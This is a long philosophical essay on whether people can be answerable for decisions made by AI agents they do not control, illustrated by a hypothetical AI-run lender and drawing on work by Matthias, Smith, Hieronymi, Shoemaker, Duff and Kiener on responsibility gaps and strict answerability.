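# Answerability as an alternative to control in responsibility for AI-made decisions

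## What it means to control a decision and what it means to answer for one

A person is answerable for a decision or a harm when others can rightly ask that person for reasons and the person owes them a reply. Answerability is one of several things people mean by responsibility. Many philosophical accounts start instead from control, which requires that a responsible person directed what happened or at least could have. In ordinary life, the person who made a decision is usually also the one to ask about it. But in an AI-run organization, where AI systems make most or all operating decisions and no human reviews each one, a person can be answerable for a decision they did not control.

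At a hypothetical lender, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) decide 40,000 loan applications a month. One human, the credit director, approves the lending policy that the agents apply but sees no individual files. The agents turn down an applicant, who writes to the lender to ask why. The director did not make the decision or know that the applicant existed. Does the director owe the applicant a reply?

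### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for praise or blame, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains. The person must have had a suitable degree of control over the action (the control condition) and must have known, or been in a position to know, what they were doing and what might follow (the knowledge condition).

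The simplest reading of control is the ability to have done otherwise. Many philosophers gave up that reading after 1969, when Harry Frankfurt described a man, Jones, who is weighing an action. Another man, Black, wants Jones to perform it and stands ready to make him. Jones goes ahead unprompted, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he still seems responsible because he acted on his own. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza used such cases to develop a weaker requirement, guidance control, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes. It requires that the process that actually produced the action be the agent's own and respond to reasons, including moral ones, in an understandable pattern. A hypnotized person lacks guidance control because they would do the same thing whatever reasons there were against it.

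The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the knowledge condition with the case of John, who presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. Mary falls and breaks an arm. Before blaming John, we would want to know whether he was aware of what the button did, that pressing it was wrong (or at least of the facts that made it wrong), that someone might get hurt, and that he had an alternative. Philosophers dispute each of these requirements, but most agree that ignorance does not excuse someone who is to blame for being ignorant. If John threw away the operating booklet unread, or walked past a sign saying what the button does, he may still be to blame.

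The credit director's case is harder to classify. The director could foresee that the agents would wrongly refuse some applicants, but not that they would refuse this one. Some philosophers think a person is responsible for a harm only if they had that specific kind of harm in mind, while others require only a general belief that someone might be harmed. On the second view, the director's ignorance of the file is a weak excuse, and even weaker if the director chose a process that guaranteed that ignorance.

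### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines disrupt a way of assigning responsibility that works well enough for ordinary machines. The operator is responsible while a machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. The operating manual sets the boundary between the two, because it describes what the machine will do and so lets the operator control it. A machine that keeps learning after delivery has no such manual. In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own parameters while in use. Nobody had enough control to be justly blamed, which leaves a responsibility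 gap, a harm for which someone ought to be responsible although no one meets the conditions for responsibility.

Having a human check every output would defeat the purpose of the machine. Matthias makes this point in a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available, arguing that nobody would need the machine if each one could have its own expert. For the lender, the obstacle is the cost of labor. If a careful look at one application takes ten minutes, 40,000 of them take about 6,700 hours, which is a month's work for about 42 people. The lender presumably bought the agents to avoid employing that many people.

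The emphasis on learning is a little dated. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) reports that many later writers trace the gap mainly to the opacity and complexity of AI systems. The lender's agents could be opaque even if they learned nothing after deployment.

Matthias began by allowing that calling people responsible can mean either that they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or that they are fit targets for resentment, gratitude, censure or praise. He then required control for responsibility in general. That requirement is easy to defend for resentment and censure, since it seems unfair to blame people for what they could not affect. But he gave no separate argument that people must have controlled an outcome before others may ask them to explain it. The case for answerability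 as an alternative to control starts from this omission.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a similar impasse by imagining an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers may have warned of that possibility, and the more autonomous the machine, the less they could predict or control its choices. The commanding officer sent it into action but did not choose the target. The machine cannot suffer in the way that punishment requires. Sparrow compared the case to the use of child soldiers, who are autonomous enough to escape their commanders' control but not enough to bear full responsibility. He concluded that deploying such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

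Yet Sparrow also wrote that the relatives of the dead are "entitled to an answer as to why they died", including who is responsible and what their reasons were. The demand, as he put it, is therefore partly for answerability, while the tests that his candidates fail concern control and punishment. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, replied that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what the machines do. The relatives would then know whom to ask, but accepting responsibility would not by itself give that person an answer to offer them.

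Scholars disagree about how wide the responsibility gap is and whether it exists. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines it as a mismatch between how much responsibility people have strong intuitions that someone should bear and how much leading theories let anyone assign. On this definition, a storm that wrecks a house leaves no gap, because nobody reasonably expects anyone to be responsible. A gap can also arise without a machine. One of the standard cases is a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company was sloppy, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) uses the term *deflationists* for those who hold that existing institutions can handle such cases and *fatalists* for those who think nothing can close the gap. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility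 gaps are and what they should be*, calls the concept defective and would split it into a difficulty in identifying who is to blame and a misalignment of control.

The lender is a fairly mild case because it has a known owner and a named director. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers an AI agent that trades stocks from bank accounts it controls and has no identifiable human owner. Anyone looking for a person to ask about that agent's decisions may find nobody.

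### Meaningful human control

One response to the gap keeps control as the basis of responsibility but loosens the requirements for control. In debates over autonomous weapons, campaigners and governments adopted the principle that humans should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, without saying exactly what that meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) adapted guidance control to define the phrase, treating the machine as part of the process through which people act. They proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

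*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently to match. A program that sorts photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies can score well and still fail this test if it has learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would then label a husky in the snow as a wolf. The lender's agents would fail in the same way if the policy was to refuse people who cannot afford the repayments, but the agents had learned to rely on some feature of the form that was only correlated with poor repayment in old records.

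*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold that person responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. A gap remains because no one person has both kinds of understanding, even though the two groups together do.

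Neither condition requires a human to approve each act. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that being "in the loop" amounts to control, since a person might only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They also allow the tracked reasons to belong to a designer, legislator or policy-maker far from the operation. So the lender could count as under meaningful human control even though nobody looked at the applicant's file, as long as the agents follow the reasons behind the policy and the director understands the agents and accepts the role. A bad decision can also meet the standard. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies it and is plainly culpable.

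### Answering, and what it is easily confused with

Even if the lender meets both conditions, the applicant still has no reply. An engineer might give a causal explanation by working out which entries in the file led to the decision, but an outside researcher with the right access could give the same explanation and owe the applicant nothing. An answer comes from someone who owes it, and it offers reasons meant to justify the decision. For example, the lender might say, "We refuse loans whose repayments would take more than 40 percent of a borrower's income, because we think such loans do more harm than good." The applicant can then dispute the income figure or the rule.

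Causing a harm is also a different matter from being morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. Their causal part is certain and their blameworthiness is doubtful. (Whether they must still answer for the explosion is a further question, and on Maximilian Kiener's view people can owe an answer without having been at fault.)

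Any blame comes after the answer, which may show that the refusal was right or that it was a mistake nobody could reasonably have prevented. Answerability also has limits. Da Silva points out that an explanation does not obviously fill a gap in culpability where people need redress. The refused applicant has standing, meaning an entitlement to demand the answer, but a curious neighbour does not. Angela Smith and David Shoemaker use the word "answerability" more narrowly, tying it to the judgments that a person's conduct reflects.

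Liability is a legal obligation to pay or undergo punishment, and it need not involve giving reasons. A lender could compensate every wrongly refused applicant without explaining the decision to any of them. Some kinds of liability, such as strict liability, require little more than a causal link, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention.

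Answerability is most often confused with accountability, as scholars of public administration use the word. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, and much later work on AI has adopted this definition. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum may be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a single journalist. The consequences can be as informal as bad publicity, and they need not come from the forum, since many ombudsmen get results without the power to punish. But Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. Publishing records is also not enough, since nobody in particular may be examining them.

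On this definition, answerability is one part of accountability. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* uses the word for the first step, in which the actor gives reasons, and Bovens himself links it to the forum's questioning. If the director owes the applicant reasons but the applicant can do nothing about a bad reply, the director is answerable but not yet accountable. A regulator able to fine the lender would add the missing sanction. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) lists bank loans among the decisions that an AI can make. Kun treats sanctions as indispensable and judges that too much of today's AI escapes questioning, discussion and sanction. In practice, Kun looks to a responsible party to face the forum's questions about the AI. *Follow the Norm* (2026), however, describes a growing tendency among users to treat AI systems themselves as accountable persons, which they are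 not.

### The director's month

The difference between controlling decisions and answering for them matters when there are many decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that the credit director works 160 hours a month and spends all of them on a single task.

| What the director does | Cases in a month | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews every decision | 40,000 | 14.4 seconds |
| Replies to every refused applicant, if 16,000 are refused and all ask | 16,000 | 36 seconds |
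| Replies to 1,000 people who ask | 1,000 | 9.6 minutes |
| Replies to 100 people who ask | 100 | 1.6 hours |

With 14.4 seconds to review each of the 40,000 files, the director would be close to the person who presses a button when a light comes on. With 1.6 hours for each of the 100 decisions that draw a demand for reasons, the director could read the whole application, compare it with the policy, speak to the applicant and reverse the refusal. The times differ because the work of steering grows with the number of decisions, while the work of answering grows with the number of demands. If a share *q* of decisions draws a demand, the same total time allows 1/*q* times as long for each answer as for each review. Here *q* is 100 in 40,000, or a quarter of one percent, so each answer can have 400 times as long.

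The advantage depends on *q* staying small. If every refused applicant asked, the director would again have only seconds for each case. But *q* may be small because people do not know that they can ask, or do not suspect that anything went wrong. An answer also comes after the refusal, when the applicant may already have lost the house or business that the loan was for. Bovens observes that actors who expect hard questions often adjust their policies beforehand, so answering can have some effect on later decisions, but it does not control the one in dispute.

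The arithmetic also doesn't settle whether the director has anything true to say. The director can speak for the policy with full authority, but knows only what the agents recorded about this file, and the reason they recorded may not be what produced the refusal. Santoni de Sio and colleagues count this as a kind of responsibility gap, in which people become less able to understand, and to explain to others, the behaviour of a system they are part of. The director could spend some of the 1.6 hours feeding in test cases and observing the outputs, which Matthias thought was the only method available for neural networks. If resubmitting the application with a higher income, for example, led to an approval, the director would know one change that would have helped the applicant, but might still not know why the agents refused the original application.

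## The argument that people answer for judgments they did not choose

The refused applicant writes to ask why. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "why?" applies. O'Brien (2021), in *Answerability Without Reasons*, finds an important insight in this definition but says it leaves open how and why people are answerable for what they do.

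According to *Reflection and Responsibility* (Hieronymi, 2013), the question of why someone acted asks what they took to count in favour of the action, which may not justify it or be true. Someone who left a conference early might say that there was nothing else worth seeing. That was their reason, even if they were wrong about the programme. "No particular reason" is also an answer, just as "none" answers the question of how much money you have in your pocket. "I didn't know I was doing that" rejects the question, like replying that you have no pockets. *Controlling Attitudes* (Hieronymi, 2004) retells one of Anscombe's cases, in which a man is pumping water to a house. If someone asks why he is poisoning the guests, and he had no idea that he was, he has nothing to defend under the description "poisoning the guests".

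In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon extended the demand for reasons beyond actions to attitudes. *Empathic Control?* (Shoemaker, 2022) explains that Scanlon held people responsible for "judgment-sensitive" attitudes, which an ideally rational person would have on judging that there was enough reason for them and would lose on judging that there was not. Fear of a snake is judgment-sensitive because it ought to fade when you see that the snake is rubber, but hunger and tiredness are not. Scanlon describes judgment-sensitive attitudes as "up to us" because they depend on our judgment about reasons, even though we cannot switch them on or off.

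Scanlon later moved partly away from this position. Angela Smith's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012) notes that in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) he puts more weight on what an attitude means for people's relationships and backs away from the idea that moral criticism implicitly demands a justification. Smith kept that idea and built a theory on it.

### From criticism to judgment

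Smith (2006), in *Control, responsibility, and moral assessment*, starts from the difference between criticizing people and merely describing them unfavourably. At school, Smith was always below average on the height chart and once failed a hearing test. Both results were mortifying, but neither was a fault, and nobody could sensibly have asked Smith to justify them. Calling someone selfish, by contrast, challenges them to defend how they have weighed other people's interests, or to admit that they weighed them badly.

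Smith argues that when we morally criticize someone, we implicitly demand a justification. This demand only makes sense for things that reflect the person's judgments about reasons. Someone can explain why they are short, for example, but they can't justify it. Many things people don't choose do reflect such judgments, including their fears, resentments, and beliefs, and what they notice or overlook. So, on this view, people are open to moral criticism for things they did not choose and cannot change at will. Smith calls this the rational relations view.

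One of Smith's examples is forgetting a friend's birthday. People don't decide to forget, and they can't remember by an effort of will. The friend may still reasonably ask, "How could you forget?", because people who care about someone tend to keep track of what matters to that person. Forgetting therefore suggests that the friend matters less to the person who forgot than both of them had thought.

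Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, replied that forgetting is a person's fault only if they could reasonably have been expected to do something that would have made remembering more likely, such as writing the date in a diary. Smith answers that friends expect you to remember, not just to take steps towards remembering. Levy's condition also threatens a regress. If you forgot to write in the diary, then by the same condition you would be responsible for that only if you could reasonably have been expected to do something still earlier to remind yourself about the diary.

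The regress is less damaging than it looks, because Levy can stop it at any conscious choice, such as when you thought of setting a reminder and didn't bother. Where there was no such choice, he can accept that people are not responsible. Smith's example also has a weakness, because forgetting is poor evidence of not caring. A person who has a concussion, or who forgets everyone's birthday, may care a lot. On the rational relations view, they could explain the lapse but would have nothing to justify, so "How could you?" would be the wrong question. But Smith's argument requires only that some lapses reflect judgments, and it seems clear that some do.

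R. Jay Wallace raised another objection, that criticizing an opinion lacks the sting of blame. We may think a philosopher's theory of causation is badly argued, but we blame the philosopher for supporting racist hiring. Smith responds that people condemn the belief that women are inherently inferior as strongly as they condemn a discriminatory act, while they barely condemn an act in support of research into supernatural causation. The moral content makes the difference, whether it belongs to a belief or an act. In either case, others can ask the philosopher for a justification.

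Smith's notion of answerability is weaker than the one in the applicant's complaint. For Smith, a person is answerable if they are open "in principle" to a demand for justification, even if nobody is in a position to make it. An imprudent person, for example, may be answerable only to themselves. The theory can therefore establish that a question makes sense without establishing that the director owes this applicant a reply, which also requires that the applicant have standing to demand one.

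### Choosing an attitude and settling a question

It may still seem unfair to ask people to defend attitudes they can't change at will. Pamela Hieronymi responds that people do exercise a kind of control over their attitudes, though not the kind they have over their hands or coffee cups.

If your life depended on testifying convincingly that the butler is innocent, but you didn't believe it and were a terrible liar, you would have an excellent reason to want the belief. But you couldn't form it for that reason, because to believe that the butler is innocent is to take it to be true, and the danger to your life has no bearing on whether he did it. You could look for evidence in his favour or, if such a thing existed, take a pill that induced the belief. Hieronymi calls this *managerial* control, in which you act on your own mind as you would on any other object. Someone who expects a 45-minute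 drive to the airport and then learns that they must leave at rush hour exercises a different kind of control. They reconsider how long the drive will take, and once they reach a new answer, they already have a new belief. This is *evaluative* control, which consists in settling a question for oneself.

Intentions work the same way. In another of Hieronymi's examples, your partner is unhappy that you don't intend to marry, but cares much more about your state of mind than about the legal arrangement. You would gladly have the intention if you never had to go through with the wedding. But you can't form it on those terms, because intending to marry requires having settled that you will.

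According to Hieronymi, this lack of discretion is part of what makes people answerable. If you could adopt a belief to win a bet, it would show nothing about what you think is true, so there would be little point in asking you to defend it. Anscombe's question "why?" applies to intentional actions because a person who acts intentionally has settled, perhaps without much thought, whether to act. Hieronymi adds that control through action cannot be the whole basis of responsibility. If people were responsible for each action only because they controlled it through another action, they would have to be responsible for that action too, and the explanation would never end.

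### One kind of responsibility or three

Gary Watson's *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996) offered a way to accept much of this while keeping stricter conditions for punishment. Watson discussed a philosopher who denied that anyone is morally responsible for anything, but who learned that some of his books had been stolen and said, "That was a shoddy thing to do." Peter van Inwagen had called this a contradiction. Watson thought it might not be, because "shoddy" describes what the theft shows about the thief's values. Calling an act shoddy *attributes* it to the thief. Holding the thief *accountable* goes further, since it makes them a legitimate target of adverse treatment, which is fair only if they had a reasonable opportunity to avoid it. Watson meant these as two kinds of responsibility, although *Two faces of responsibility for beliefs* notes that later writers, especially after Levy,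 came to treat them as rival theories.

A person can have a chance to avoid a penalty without having control over what happened. In an example of Watson's that Shoemaker recounts, someone takes a job keeping order at a dance hall and then has no control over an unruly crowd. The employer may still fairly dismiss them, because they could have turned down the job. On similar grounds, the lender could fairly dismiss the credit director after a run of bad refusals if the director accepted the post on those terms, even if the director could not have prevented the refusals or said why any of them happened.

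David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) distinguishes three conceptions of responsibility. It argues that Scanlon conflates attributability and answerability and ignores the importance of accountability. The table below sets out the version of the distinction in Shoemaker's 2015 book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, as described in Metapsychology's review.

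| Kind of responsibility | What others assess | Typical feelings | What it requires of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character | Admiration or disdain | Cares and commitments that show in their attitudes |
| Answerability | Judgment | Pride or regret | The ability to weigh reasons for doing one thing instead of another |
| Accountability | Regard for others | Gratitude or anger | The ability to see other people's interests as reasons |

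*Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (Tigard 2021) reports that Shoemaker's test for answerability is whether the person could in principle cite "instead of" reasons. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews account of *Responsibility from the Margins*, this requires more than being able to say what one saw in an action. The person must also have access to the reasons on the other side and be able to judge between them. Suppose that a human loan officer turned down the applicant. Saying that the income looked low would not be enough. The officer would have to be able to explain why that called for a refusal instead of, say, an approval.

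To show that the three kinds of responsibility can occur separately, Shoemaker describes a mother who still loves her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Shoemaker holds that her love is attributable to her because it is part of who she is, but that she has no reasons to give for it. Smith doubts that she has no reasons. A mother who gave the boy up for adoption at birth and never saw him again would presumably not feel the same, which suggests that the love responds to a shared history and that the mother in Shoemaker's example would offer that history as her reason. Smith concedes that examples cannot settle the case.

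Smith's stronger reply is that attributability without answerability isn't responsibility. Severe obsessive-compulsive disorder explains much about a person's motives and how they treat others, but we don't hold people responsible for having it. If we call Joe a coward for not visiting Bill in hospital, and then learn that the disorder kept Joe at home, we take the word back. This is a problem for any account that counts whatever explains a person's motives as an expression of their character. Shoemaker could reply that such a disorder is not part of who Joe is, but he would then need a principled way to tell which motives belong to a person without asking whether the person could defend them.

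Shoemaker distinguishes accountability from answerability with two stories about a married couple, George and Martha. In one, Martha hints before each anniversary at the gift she would like, but George misses the hints and brings her carnations, her least favourite flowers, until she quietly gives up hoping for anything better. In the other, she discovers that he has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks George is merely answerable for the flowers but accountable for the affairs. Smith sees one kind of responsibility in the two stories, and two failures of very different seriousness. Suppose Martha finally loses her temper with George about the carnations. He has done nothing new, so it would be odd if her outburst gave him a new kind of responsibility for the flowers.

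That reply seems right about George, but Shoemaker has since attacked the idea of judgment it depends on, arguing that Smith's "judgments" sound at first like considered verdicts but later include anything a person cares about or finds significant. Experiments on self-knowledge also suggest that people readily make up reasons when asked, so a fluent answer may not report any judgment the person already held. In *Judgmental Alternatives, Empathy, and Moral Responsibility*, Talbert also criticizes the threefold division, finding the abilities Shoemaker uses to separate the three kinds less well motivated than Shoemaker supposes.

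### How much turns on the word "control"

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza wrote in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that a responsible agent "must control his behavior in a suitable sense". They mean guidance control, the kind that Frankfurt's Jones has. As Shoemaker describes it, a person's responses to reasons must make sense to an outside observer and be at least minimally grounded in reality. A clerk who would stop stealing if the till held exactly 1,000 dollars, but not if it held 999 or 1,001, responds to something, but not in a way that anyone could recognize as sensitivity to reasons.

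A defender of guidance control can therefore agree with Smith. Smith holds people responsible for attitudes that depend on their judgment about reasons, and Fischer and Ravizza's theory already treats responsiveness to reasons as a form of control. Smith's allies have few grounds to object to the word "control", since, as Shoemaker points out, Smith writes of "rational control" and Hieronymi of "evaluative control".

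We can test whether a dispute is verbal by dropping the disputed word and seeing what people still disagree about. Without the word "control", all these philosophers can say that an ordinary thief is responsible, since the thief chose to steal and did so for reasons. Smith excuses people with genuine phobias, and a defender of guidance control would probably do the same, because a phobia persists whatever reasons there are against it. They still disagree about the forgotten birthday. If no earlier choice of yours led to the lapse, Smith may hold you responsible, but Levy will not. A defender of guidance control could go either way, depending on whether the workings of memory count as responsive to reasons. So Smith's disagreement with Fischer and Ravizza is largely about what to call something both sides accept, while the one with Levy is about who is responsible.

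The remaining dispute seems to be mostly about harm. As Shoemaker describes it, the leading argument for a control condition is that blame sanctions or hurts people, and that it is unfair to do this to someone who had no chance to avoid it. Rudy-Hiller, in *It's (almost) all about desert*, traces the field's seemingly intractable debates to disagreement about the role deserved harm should play in a theory of responsibility. Smith accepts that the conditions for responsibility would have to be much stricter if being responsible meant deserving eternal damnation. If the need for control grows with the severity of what others may do to a person, it should be fairly weak when they only ask for reasons. Being asked for reasons can also harm a person (it can take up a working day or damage a career), but usually less than punishment does.

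This argument doesn't show that responsibility and answerability are the same thing. In *Moral Responsibility and the Moral Community*, Zimmerman (2016) rejects that popular view, along with the wider idea that responsibility is essentially a matter between people. O'Brien accepts that people are answerable for their intentional actions, but denies that this is because they act for reasons. O'Brien argues that the demand for an answer is fundamentally about practical standards, and that people are open to it because they carry out actions and can be criticized for how they do so.

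### Refusals that express no person's judgment

On the theories of Scanlon, Smith and Hieronymi, the credit director is answerable for judging that loans with repayments above 40 percent of income do more harm than good, that AI agents were fit to apply this rule, and that nobody needed to look at individual files. The applicant can ask for the reasons for each judgment. On Smith's view, the director is also answerable for some things that involved no decision. If the director failed to notice that complaints from one district had doubled, that inattention may reflect a judgment about whose complaints matter. Before holding the director responsible, Levy would look for something the director could reasonably have done to make noticing more likely.

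It is harder to say whose judgment the refusal itself expresses, and much depends on how the agents reached it. Suppose that the repayments would have taken 45 percent of the applicant's income and the agents simply applied the rule. The director had already decided the matter for everyone in that position and can explain why the lender refuses such loans. The refusal expresses the director's judgment, even though that judgment was about a class of people.

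Now suppose the agents misread the income or relied on an irrelevant feature of the form. The director never judged that such a person should go without a loan. If the applicant asked "Why did you refuse me?", the director could truthfully reply, as the man at the pump did, that they didn't know they were doing so.

A third possibility is that the policy allows exceptions for unusually strong business plans, and the agents found this plan ordinary. Here the lender has delegated the judgment itself to the agents. The director could read the plan now and might even agree with them, but that would be a new judgment, and the director's reasons for it would not be the lender's reasons for turning the applicant down.

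Hieronymi's work suggests one way to connect the director to the agents' mistakes. People are responsible for many things besides their own actions and attitudes, such as a dog's misbehaviour or a car's worn-out brakes. Hieronymi calls this responsibility *jurisdictional*. These things are in some sense yours, others rightly expect you to look after them, and their condition reflects on you even when you can't trace it to a particular decision. The lender's agents are plausibly in the director's jurisdiction in the same way. But Hieronymi explains jurisdictional responsibility partly by the fact that people can affect and control such things through what they do. So the theory doesn't require people to control their own attitudes by choice, but it appeals to that kind of control for dogs, cars and, presumably, AI agents. Jurisdictional responsibility also limits what the director can say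 about the agents' mistakes, just as the owner of a dog that bites a visitor can explain the training and the broken fence but has no reasons to offer for the bite.

Da Silva (2024) notes in *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* that gaps in answerability may arise even if gaps in accountability turn out to be illusory. The wrongly refused applicant could face a gap in answerability. The lender could compensate the applicant and dismiss the director, perhaps fairly in both cases, and the refusal might still not have expressed any person's judgment. The company or the AI system might have made a judgment of its own, if either is capable of one. If neither did, anyone who owes the applicant an answer must owe it for some reason other than having judged that the lender should refuse.

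## Answering for harm a machine caused when no one was at fault

Someone might owe a person refused credit an answer simply because the refusal affects that person. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, observes that accounts of responsibility for technology mostly study the person who acts and neglect the person affected, whom Coeckelbergh calls the responsibility *patient*. In one of Coeckelbergh's examples, a banker cannot explain why an AI system recommends refusing someone credit. The banker fails the knowledge condition because they do not know what they are doing. They also fail the customer, who can rightly ask why and gets no answer. A banker who understood the system but kept silent would satisfy the knowledge condition and still fail the customer.

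On this view, AI systems should be explainable mainly so that one human can explain their decisions to another. That makes the task easier in one respect, because people rarely expect a complete causal history from each other, only the parts that matter to them. But the banker has to know what matters to the customer, and Coeckelbergh recommends asking the people affected what they want explained. In areas such as high-frequency trading and some military systems, machines act so fast that the question always comes too late, and Coeckelbergh thinks society should consider whether to allow so much automation at all.

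The applicant's need for an answer does not determine who owes it, though. Coeckelbergh assumes that AI systems lack the freedom and consciousness that responsibility requires, and concludes that humans must be responsible for what the systems do. Someone who believes in responsibility gaps can accept the assumption and reject the conclusion, since perhaps nobody is responsible. There may also be many candidates. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, they included the software developers, the carmaker, Uber, the person in the car, the pedestrian and the state as regulator.

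### Duties before and after

In *Answering for Crime* (2007), the legal philosopher Antony Duff understands responsibility as answerability and separates it from liability. He argues that what people must answer for after an event depends on what they had to look after before it, which narrows the list of people who must answer for a harm. Parents have to answer for a child's truancy because it was their job to get the child to school. A shopkeeper who sold the child crisps at eleven that morning does not, even though the shopkeeper knew more about where the child was. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to people who hand work over to AI agents in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*.

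The principle fits the credit director, whose job presumably includes seeing that the lender refuses people only for good reasons. A person can have such a duty without controlling each case, as a lifeguard is responsible for the safety of everyone in the pool without controlling how they swim. But must someone who has done the whole job properly still answer for harm that happens anyway?

Duff (2009), in *Strict Responsibility, Moral and Criminal*, opens with a person who accidentally damages someone else's property through no fault of their own. They deserve neither blame nor a conviction, and most people would say that they have an excuse. But offering an excuse is already a way of answering for the damage. A driver who tells the owner of a flattened fence, "I had the brakes checked on Monday and they failed on Tuesday," is answering for it, while a passer-by would just say, "It wasn't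 me."

### Strict moral answerability

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), credits Duff with the idea that moral answerability can be strict, meaning that it requires no negligence, ill will or other fault. Kiener's own version says that a person must answer for a harm if

1. they caused it (the causation clause), and
2. they already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind (the obligation clause).

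Meeting both clauses is enough to make a person answerable, but people may also become answerable in other ways, such as through the judgments that Smith and Hieronymi discuss. A person can meet both clauses even after doing everything the obligation required.

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined a blameless lorry driver hitting and killing a child. Williams used the case to describe "agent-regret", the particular sorrow of having been the one who did it. Kiener assumes that the driver was not negligent and could not have foreseen the accident. But the driver still caused it, and anyone who drives has an obligation to guard against collisions. So the child's parents can demand an answer, and the driver owes them one.

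Kiener suggests that the driver's answer can be as short as "I did my best, but I failed, and that failure was beyond my control." A crash investigator could tell the parents far more about speeds and braking distances, but the driver's reply acknowledges his part in the death and assures them that he took care. Kiener therefore thinks the driver himself owes the parents an answer, even if they already know exactly what happened and that he was careful.

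Kiener's *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) presents the case as a paradox of three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true, and offers strict answerability as the solution. The case is puzzling because the driver did nothing wrong, yet it would be very odd for him to treat the parents as any other stranger would.

The parents' standing amounts to a power to change what the driver is obliged to do. He may already have other duties, such as stopping to help, but their question puts him under a duty to reply. If a reporter asks the same question, he can decline to answer. The parents can also release him from this duty, just as someone can release you from a promise. Duff makes this relationship part of responsibility itself. He regards the claim that someone is responsible for something as incomplete until we specify to whom, as Gardner (2011) reports in *Relations of Responsibility*.

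Like strict liability, strict answerability applies whatever the person's state of mind was. They differ mainly in what the person owes, which is a reply under strict answerability and a payment or penalty under strict liability. Under strict liability, a shop that sells contaminated food may have to pay even if it tested every batch. Under strict answerability, "we tested every batch" is a good answer and may be enough to clear the shop of blame. Kiener also notes that strict liability belongs to the law, but this difference is less secure because *Strict Moral Liability* (2019) argues that strict liability exists in morality too.

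A closer legal parallel is the reverse burden of proof, which Kiener (2025) draws on in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*. Normally a prosecutor has to prove every part of the case, but some laws require the accused to prove a particular point in their own defence. Strict answerability likewise leaves it to the driver to show that he was careful, so the parents need not show that he was careless. This would matter a lot to someone refused a loan, who has no access to the lender's records and could hardly prove negligence.

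### The next best thing

Most philosophers don't recognize strict answerability as a kind of moral responsibility, so Kiener has to argue for it. He starts from John Gardner's view that when we fail to act on a reason, even justifiably, the reason does not "evaporate" but becomes a reason to do the next best thing. If you had reason to take your children to the beach today and didn't, you now have reason to take them tomorrow, make it up to them some other way, or at least apologize.

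Kiener then asks what the next best thing would be for the lorry driver. He must not dismiss the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him. That would be callous, and it would harm the parents further by treating what happened to them as unimportant, which Kiener calls *expressive harm*. By answering, the driver avoids this harm and accepts that the accident has connected him to the parents and entitled them to ask something of him. Kiener concludes that answering is at least part of the next best thing, though he describes this as an inference to the best explanation, not a conclusive argument.

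It is unclear which reason the driver failed to act on, since by assumption he took all the care a driver should. Kiener replies that there is still a mismatch between what the driver's precautions were for and what happened. A simpler reply is that the driver had both a duty to be careful and a reason not to run over the child, and he fulfilled only the duty. But everyone has a reason not to injure other people, whether or not they have a special duty to guard against it. Even if John had no duty to find out what the button that started Mary's treadmill did, it would be callous of him to walk away as if her broken arm had nothing to do with him.

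So the argument may support a broader claim than the two clauses do. Kiener can accept this, because the clauses are only meant to be sufficient. But the obligation clause is important in cases involving AI, because it excludes parties such as the electricity company from those who must answer. That limit would disappear if causing harm were enough.

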